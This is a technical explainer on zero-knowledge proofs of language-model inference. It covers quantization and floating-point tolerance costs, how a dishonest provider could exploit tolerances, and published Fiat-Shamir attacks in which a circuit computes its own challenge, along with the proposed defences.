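For comparison, an ordinary 8-bit floating-point version of Qwen2.5-32B raised perplexity by 0.7% and kept the same top token at 95.5% of positions. If the integer version's disagreements were independent across positions, its reply would diverge from the original's after about seven tokens. The small losses on GSM8K show that the two replies usually still give answers of the same quality. But a provider that wants valid proofs has to serve the integer version and accept the loss. More precise queries and keys, two kinds of activation used in attention, would remove about 37% of the gap in perplexity for Qwen2.5-32B. Solberg estimates that this would increase proving time by 30% at 4,096 tokens and 68% at 16,384.

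The alternative is to commit to the floating-point values the server computed and check them within a tolerance. Wang and colleagues set this tolerance by measuring how much real hardware varies, while Song derives it from declared rounding rules. For each sampled block, the proof computes the block's exact result from the committed inputs, bounds the possible rounding error, and accepts the committed output if it falls within that bound. Errors do not build up from block to block because each check starts from the values the server used.

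The steps have to be small. Song derived a rigorous tolerance for a whole layer of Qwen3-0.6B, but it was typically about $10^{87}$ times as large as the change the layer makes, so practically any output would have passed. FlashProve-Next therefore records the inputs of every matrix multiplication, which produces about seven times as much data as recording only the layer boundaries.

Honest computations passed all 392,928 checks in Song's tests on two small models, but this result depends on the server's settings. By default, the PyTorch library may add some partial sums at reduced precision. With this setting on, 2,268 of 3,024 tested rows in Qwen3-0.6B exceeded the tolerance, by up to 31 times. Turning the setting off and computing the final scores at higher precision slowed serving by 1% to 3%.

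A tolerance wide enough to accept rounding errors also lets a provider cheat. Attention gives most earlier tokens in a long text very little weight, and dropping them may change the result by less than rounding does. Song calculated how much work a provider could skip this way if it knew exactly which tokens would not matter.

| Length of text | Computation a provider could skip | The same, if the server records one more number per attention head and token |
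|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 12–15% | 6–8% |
| 16,384 tokens | 34–40% | 19–24% |
| 32,768 tokens | 52–55% | 33–37% |

These are upper limits, because a real provider would have to guess which tokens to drop. None of the skipped work would count as bad, so more samples would not help.

There is also some room in the choice of tokens. Let $\delta$ measure how far the tolerance can shift the probabilities. FlashProve-Next sorts the vocabulary into buckets of 32 tokens and picks a bucket before it picks a token. If a token has probability $\pi$ and its bucket has probability $\pi_b$, a provider that exploits the tolerance can output the token with probability at most about

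$$(1+2\delta)\,\pi+\delta\,\pi_b.$$

When the server computes the scores at high precision, $\delta$ is about 0.0025 at temperature 1. A token with a probability of 1% in a bucket of 5% could then appear at most 1.02% of the time. At the lower precision common in production, $\delta$ can reach 0.24 and the limit rises to 2.7%. Song therefore requires high-precision scores.

Tolerances also make grinding easier. A provider can change the last bit of one committed activation, stay within the tolerance and get a new root, so it could redraw the challenge even in a system without salts. An exact integer model leaves only one valid trace for each reply, but if the commitment contains a salt, the provider can still redraw the challenge by changing the salt.

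### What grows with length

A longer text requires more work for each token, because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. Solberg measured this by proving the same number of tokens in two ways, split into four separate texts and as one long text.

| | One text of 4,096 tokens | Four texts of 4,096 tokens | One text of 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed values | 117 billion | 355 billion | 638 billion |
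| Table lookups | 108 billion | 431 billion | 720 billion |
| Lookup chunks | 103 | 416 | 726 |
| Proving time | 92.5 s | 253 s | 398 s |
| Proof size | 134.8 MiB | 239.0 MiB | 345.7 MiB |
| Verification on one processor core | 18.8 s | 26.8 s | 40.2 s |

The single long text took 57% longer to prove than the four short ones. A text of 32,768 tokens did not fit into the 96 GB of memory on Solberg's GPU. Soundness does not worsen in the same way, because the extra lookup chunks do not change the error of the lookup test.

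FlashProve-Next takes the same number of samples regardless of reply length, so more tampering can go undetected in a longer reply. One per cent of the tokens is 40 in a 4,000-token reply and 400 in a 40,000-token reply. With 105 samples, the chance of sampling a single altered token falls from 2.6% in the shorter reply to 0.26% in the longer one.

The proof still grows with the length of the reply. It must hide which positions the challenge selected, so each sampled attention step needs room for the longest history it could have read. Song estimates that a straightforward design for Qwen3-0.6B would need about 0.5 trillion committed values at 4,096 tokens and 4 trillion at 32,768, and that committing to the whole history once would reduce these to about 3.4 billion and 5 to 7 billion, respectively. The full 315-sample proof that Song ran covered 152 tokens, including 116 of hidden reasoning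 and 10 of visible answer.

Recording the trace also slows the server. With the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, throughput fell by 1.2% for a single request with a 256-token context and by 13% for eight requests with 8,192-token contexts.

The number of attempts grows over the life of the service. A service that proved 1% of a billion replies a day would use up the budget of $2^{30}$ draws in FlashProve-Next's external-seed mode in 107 days. After three years, the error bound would have risen from about one in a million to about one in 100,000. If the service split each reply into 40 segments with separate draws, it would use up the original budget in less than three days.

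## When a real hash function replaces the random oracle

The soundness bounds in the earlier sections hold for a random oracle, but every deployed system uses a fixed program such as SHA-3. A table of a random function from 256-bit inputs to 256-bit outputs would take $2^{264}$ bits, while the code for SHA-3 fits on a page or two. Matthew Green explains on the blog A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering that the security proofs rely on nobody having a short description of the hash function. Anyone who has one can build the function into other programs, including the program that a proof is about.

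In the counting argument for one challenge, the statement and first message determined which challenges were favourable, and the oracle then drew its answer independently. If the statement is about a program that computes the hash, the hash's answer is no longer independent of it. A cheater may be able to write the program so that the hash returns the favourable challenge.

### Protocols built to fail

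Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi showed in 1998 that some schemes are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. Roughly, their signature scheme works normally unless the message is a short program that predicts the hash function's output, in which case it returns the secret key. An attacker can submit a real hash function's own code as that program, but no such program exists for a random oracle.

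Boaz Barak (2001) and Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai (2003) found similar failures of the Fiat-Shamir transform itself. *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Arnon and Yogev, 2025) illustrates the idea with a toy protocol in which the prover claims to know a secret input $w$ for which a circuit $C$ outputs $y$. A circuit is a computation written as a network of simple operations.

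1. The prover fixes $C$ and $y$ and sends a commitment to $w$.
2. The verifier replies with a random string $\rho$.
3. The prover reveals $C$ and $w$.
4. The verifier accepts if $C(w)=y$, or if $C(w)$ is a 0 followed by $\rho$.

With a live verifier, the extra condition in step 4 does little harm because the prover must fix $C$ and $w$ before it learns $\rho$. If a hash supplies $\rho$ instead, the prover can write a circuit that computes this hash and outputs a 0 followed by the result. This circuit never outputs a string that begins with 1, but the prover can claim that it does, and the verifier will accept.

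Nobody would include that extra condition in a protocol meant for use, so practitioners mostly ignored such examples. In 2019, James Bartusek and colleagues came closer to practice by breaking the standard way of building proofs from hash trees, but only with a contrived component. A lecturer on MIT OpenCourseWare still told students in 2023 that no natural application was known to be secure with a random oracle but insecure with a real hash function.

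### A false claim about a standard protocol

*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) gives an example from a widely studied design that combines the GKR protocol with a polynomial commitment to the circuit's secret input. Expander uses the same combination, according to Polyhedra's *GKR protocol in Expander*.

The prover commits to $w$ and claims that the circuit outputs $y$. GKR starts from the value of $y$'s multilinear extension at a random point $r$ and works back to a claim about $w$. With the transform, $r$ is a hash of the circuit's digest (a short value that identifies the circuit), the claimed output and the commitment to $w$. The hash covers the whole statement, so this attack does not rely on omitted inputs like those OtterSec later found in Expander.

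The verifier tests the output at only one point, so a false output passes if its extension agrees with the true output's extension at that point. This has the same effect as the extra condition in the toy protocol. In a large field, a live verifier almost never picks a point where the two extensions agree.

A cheater wants a circuit whose true output agrees with the false claim at the challenge $r$. But writing a precomputed $r$ into the circuit changes the circuit's digest, which changes $r$. In A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering's *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)*, Green compares this to a time traveller who kills their own grandfather. Khovratovich and colleagues avoid this problem with a circuit $C^*$ that receives its own digest as an input and computes the challenge itself.

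1. Read the input $w$ as a circuit digest.
2. Compute $\alpha$, the commitment to $w$.
3. Compute $\gamma=h(w,(0,0),\alpha)$.
4. Output $(\gamma,\gamma-1)$.

The two outputs always differ by one, so no input makes $C^*$ output $(0,0)$. The cheater claims that some input does, and uses the digest of $C^*$ as $w$. The verifier then hashes the same three values as the circuit, so the challenge $r$ equals $\gamma$.

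The extension of the true output is the line $\gamma-X$, which is zero at $X=\gamma$. The extension of $(0,0)$ is zero everywhere, so the two agree at $\gamma$, the one point the verifier checks. For example, if $\gamma$ is 37 in arithmetic modulo 101, the true output is $(37,36)$, and the line $37-X$ is zero only at 37. The claim that remains is true, so the transcript is no longer doomed and the cheater can finish the proof honestly.

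The attack succeeds every time without any search, so a larger field would not help. It works for any hash function and any commitment scheme, provided that the circuit is deep enough to compute both. Depth is the number of consecutive layers of arithmetic. If the commitment has depth $d_{\text{comm}}$ and the hash has depth $d_h$, the protocol must allow circuits of depth

$$d\ge d_{\text{comm}}+d_h+O(1),$$

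where $O(1)$ stands for a fixed number of extra layers. The cheater must also be able to choose the circuit after learning the hash function and the parameters of the commitment scheme.

### Hiding the attack in a useful circuit

A circuit that computes only its own challenge would look suspicious, so Khovratovich and colleagues extended the attack to ordinary computations. It works on any circuit $C$ whose secret input is at least as long as the digest. Given an input $x^*$ and a false output $y^*$, a cheater can build another circuit that computes the same function as $C$, and then prove that this circuit outputs $y^*$ on $x^*$.

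The new circuit ends with a selection step,

$$S(a,b,c,d)=(a-b)(c-d)+d,$$

which returns $c$ if $a=b+1$ and $d$ if $a=b$. The circuit computes the correct output $y$ and a number $\gamma$, and then returns $S(\gamma,\gamma-1,y,y^*)$. Since the first two values always differ by one, the result is always $y$.

The cheater claims in the proof that the four values were $(0,0,y,y^*)$, which would give $y^*$. GKR reduces this to a claim about the extension of the four values at one random point. The extensions of the true and false values differ by a product that contains the factor $\gamma-z_1$, where $z_1$ is the first coordinate of the point. If $z_1=\gamma$, the difference is zero and the verifier can't detect the false values. The circuit can ensure this by simulating the first rounds of its own proof, including the hashed challenges, and using the resulting coordinate as $\gamma$.

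For a circuit with $\ell$ output values, this adds the depth of the commitment plus some multiple of $d_h\log\ell$. Testing the circuit on sample inputs would not reveal the added steps, because its outputs are always correct. An inspector would have to find them in the circuit's code, and obfuscation can make that difficult. The attack does not seem to apply to very simple circuits that have one standard form, such as those that some lookup checks use to multiply a long list of numbers.

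A circuit fixed before the hash function is chosen can still be unsafe if it runs programs supplied as data. Khovratovich and colleagues sketch an attack on a circuit that simulates a general-purpose computer for a set number of steps. The secret input is a program that reconstructs its own code, computes the coming challenge from that code and returns the result. This version of the attack is very inefficient.

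A more efficient version of the attack targets a circuit that reads the description of another circuit and runs it. The cheater needs to separate the commitment to the description from the commitment to the rest of the input, which is possible when adding two commitments gives a commitment to the sum. The researchers could not directly attack commitments based on Merkle trees, but many modern systems put different polynomials under separate Merkle roots, which provides the separation the attack needs.

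### How far the danger extends

Khovratovich and colleagues call their finding very concerning and ask cryptographers to re-examine other protocols in use. In Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025), Bruce Schneier expects no practical break to follow and calls the situations involved "still highly contrived". He also says the result makes general security proofs for the transform impossible. Goldwasser and Kalai had already ruled out a proof that covers every protocol. The 2025 result is new because it shows the transform failing on a protocol that people had designed for use.

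The practical risk depends largely on who writes the circuit. A service that proves any program its users submit has to consider the attack, because a cheater can submit $C^*$. If a trusted party has written a simple circuit that everyone can inspect, the cheater can't add the hash computation the attack needs.

Khovratovich and colleagues suggest restricting circuits so that they cannot compute the challenge hash, for example by limiting their depth. A designer can also make the hash deeper by applying it several times, or make the circuit shallower by committing to some of its intermediate values. The researchers do not know whether these measures are enough. After they told Polyhedra about the attack, Polyhedra introduced mitigations of this kind in Expander.

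### Making the challenge hard to compute

Arnon and Yogev consider such restrictions "highly impractical", because hash functions are designed to be small, while proof systems are meant for large computations. Their alternative, XFS, adds a puzzle between the prover's message and the challenge.

1. The prover hashes the statement and its first message to get a puzzle.
2. It solves the puzzle.
3. It hashes the statement, the message and the solution to get the challenge.

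The proof includes the solution, which the verifier can check quickly. A circuit that computes the challenge has to solve the puzzle itself, and the designer makes the puzzle too hard for a circuit of the permitted size. The cheater cannot solve the puzzle first and supply the solution as an input, because a new input changes the commitment and therefore the puzzle.

XFS needs a puzzle that a short computation has only a negligible chance of solving. The usual puzzle, finding a nonce that gives a hash with 30 leading zero bits, would be too weak. A cheater could build one fixed nonce into the circuit and vary the commitment until that nonce worked, which would take about a billion attempts.

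Arnon and Yogev proved XFS secure in a model where circuits can query the random oracle. The ordinary transform is insecure in that model, so the model captures how the known attacks work. Their theorem covers only three-message protocols, while a GKR proof has many rounds. The theorem also cannot rule out attacks that exploit the internal structure of a particular hash function.

Google's Longfellow, a GKR-based system, already uses a form of this defence. It appends zero bytes to the hash input in proportion to the length of the transcript, according to *Independent Security Analysis of Longfellow ZK* (Cascudo, Hazay and colleagues, 2025). The verifier must also hash these bytes, but its running time is not the bottleneck. Longfellow also proves one specific computation instead of arbitrary programs, and its challenge hash has more layers and gates than the circuit Longfellow proves. Using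 such a large hash would be difficult for a language model, because a hash larger than the model's whole computation would make verification very slow.

### Restricting the cheater's computing power

Another question is whether the problem would disappear if the cheater were weaker. Chen, Chen and colleagues studied cheaters that can perform many operations in parallel but very few in sequence, in *Fiat-Shamir for Bounded-Depth Adversaries*, presented at a 2026 conference. This limit applies to the cheater's own computation, not to the circuit in the statement.

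Their results differ for proofs and arguments. Only proofs are sound against provers with unlimited computing power. For some proofs, they constructed explicit hash functions that keep the transform sound against these weak cheaters, under a relatively mild assumption from complexity theory. For arguments, they showed that the transform can fail even against such cheaters. If suitable collision-resistant hash functions exist, every efficient hash function fails for at least one argument. They also constructed a single argument that fails with every hash function computable in the same small depth.

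A real provider can perform long sequential computations, so these results do not protect a deployed system. But the distinction between proofs and arguments matters for inference. GKR by itself is a proof, and Chen and colleagues note that cryptographers have explicit hash functions for it that do not require a random oracle. A provider could use GKR alone only if the verifier knew the weights and could evaluate their extension. Once the provider commits to secret weights or lookup values, the protocol becomes an argument and the guarantee no longer applies. Arnon and Yogev point out that the known constructions are also often too slow to use in practice.

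### Could a language model compute its own challenge?

Khovratovich and colleagues discuss arithmetic circuits in general, so applying their attack to language models requires some extrapolation. Someone who runs an open model does not choose the program, because the developer has published the architecture and weights. The attack would then need a dishonest developer or a backdoor in the circuit that represents the model. The provider of a closed model chooses the weights, and a fixed architecture then resembles a universal circuit with the weights as its program.

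In principle, weights can make a neural network compute a hash. Let bits be 0 or 1, and let $\text{ReLU}(t)$ be $t$ if $t$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Two basic logic gates are then

$$a\text{ AND }b=\text{ReLU}(a+b-1),\qquad a\text{ XOR }b=a+b-2\,\text{ReLU}(a+b-1).$$

Enough layers of such gates can compute SHA-3. Registering the weights in advance would not prevent the attack, because $C^*$ is also fixed before the proof begins. The provider could supply the digest later through a hidden prompt or another private input.

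A working attack on a realistic model would be much harder than this suggests. The weights would have to compute the hash exactly despite normalisation, attention and rounding, while still producing text good enough that clients noticed nothing. The hash would also have to affect the output in the right way. The extended attack achieves this with a selection step that the cheater adds at the end of the circuit, but a language model ends with a fixed calculation of token scores. These obstacles make the attack look impractical, but they do not prove that the system is secure.

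The order of commitments offers better protection. In the GKR attack, the circuit can compute the hash without the prover committing to the steps of that computation. Sable and FlashProve-Next commit to the computation before they draw the challenges that test it. A model in either system could compute its challenge in advance only by hashing a commitment that already includes a record of that hashing. Khovratovich and colleagues know of no attack on protocols that commit to the full trace, though they warn that one may exist. The most exposed design would run GKR through the whole model and commit only to the weights and private inputs.

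FlashProve-Next also hides the model's architecture. Song treats the graph of operations as committed data, and a general checking circuit reads it. This makes the system more like a universal circuit, so it is especially important to commit to the trace early.

An external challenge would also defeat the published attack if it arrived after the provider had committed to the weights and all private inputs. The circuit could not take the challenge as an input, so the circuit's output could not depend on it. A nonce that the client sends with the request would not help, because the provider could include it in a private input before committing.

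### Different hashes inside and outside the proof

FlashProve-Next uses BLAKE3 or SHA-3 to derive challenges and Poseidon2 to commit to the trace and weights. The proof has to check the Poseidon2 computations but not the challenge hash.

BLAKE3 and SHA-3 mostly manipulate individual bits, which ordinary processors do quickly. A proof over a large field represents each bit as a field element, so even an XOR requires a multiplication, since $a\text{ XOR }b=a+b-2ab$. The core of SHA-3 performs 1,600 AND operations in each of 24 rounds, which adds up to 38,400 multiplications before counting the XORs.

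Poseidon2 works directly with field elements, and its only nonlinear operation raises an element to a fixed small power. Song's totals imply about 117 of these operations per call. One call absorbs only about 64 bytes, compared with up to 168 for the SHA-3 family, but it still takes far less work to prove.

That efficiency becomes a disadvantage if the same kind of hash supplies the challenges, because a cheater can compute the hash with a shallower circuit. Remainder, a GKR prover described in Worldcoin's *Fiat-Shamir*, derives its challenges from Poseidon, the predecessor of Poseidon2, on the assumption that Poseidon's internal permutation behaves like an ideal one. This choice alone does not make Remainder insecure, because a cheater would also need control over a suitable circuit. Using SHA-3 for the challenges means the attack needs a larger circuit, but does not rule it out.

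### Proofs that check hash computations

Using Poseidon2 inside the proof requires the extra assumption that an extractor could have observed every Poseidon2 computation behind the trace before the relevant challenge. Nobody can verify this, because Poseidon2 is a public formula that a prover can evaluate on its own computer in any way it likes.

The second part of the assumption is that the constraints in the proof describe Poseidon2's permutation exactly. Developers can test this or prove it formally.

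Researchers have proposed an *arithmetized* random oracle, which adds a second oracle, used inside a proof to check statements about the first. Song uses that model to state the assumption but does not rely on any of its theorems. The assumption affects only the claim that an extractor can recover the provider's data, not Song's argument that the proof hides that data.

Opening the weight commitment outside the proof would avoid the assumption for the weights, but each opening would disclose a few positions of the same encoded weights. Anyone who collected these positions from enough replies could decode the original weights.

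The problem is more direct in *recursive* proofs, which show that another proof passed verification. A provider might use one to combine the proofs for 20 turns of a conversation into one short proof. The combined proof's circuit has to run the verifier of the earlier proofs, including the hash that derives their challenges. Nobody can write such a circuit for a random oracle. A real hash makes the circuit possible, but the usual security proof then no longer applies, as A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering points out.

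This does not mean that every recursive system is vulnerable. A fixed circuit that honestly runs a verifier does not output the specially chosen values the attack needs. But the designer of a recursive system cannot defend against the attack by keeping the hash out of the circuit, because recursion requires the hash to be there.

Song avoids recursion by having the verifier check every turn's proof separately, but the proofs accumulate. Song's faster prover produces 8 MiB proofs for Qwen3-0.6B, so a 20-turn conversation would need 160 MiB of proofs.
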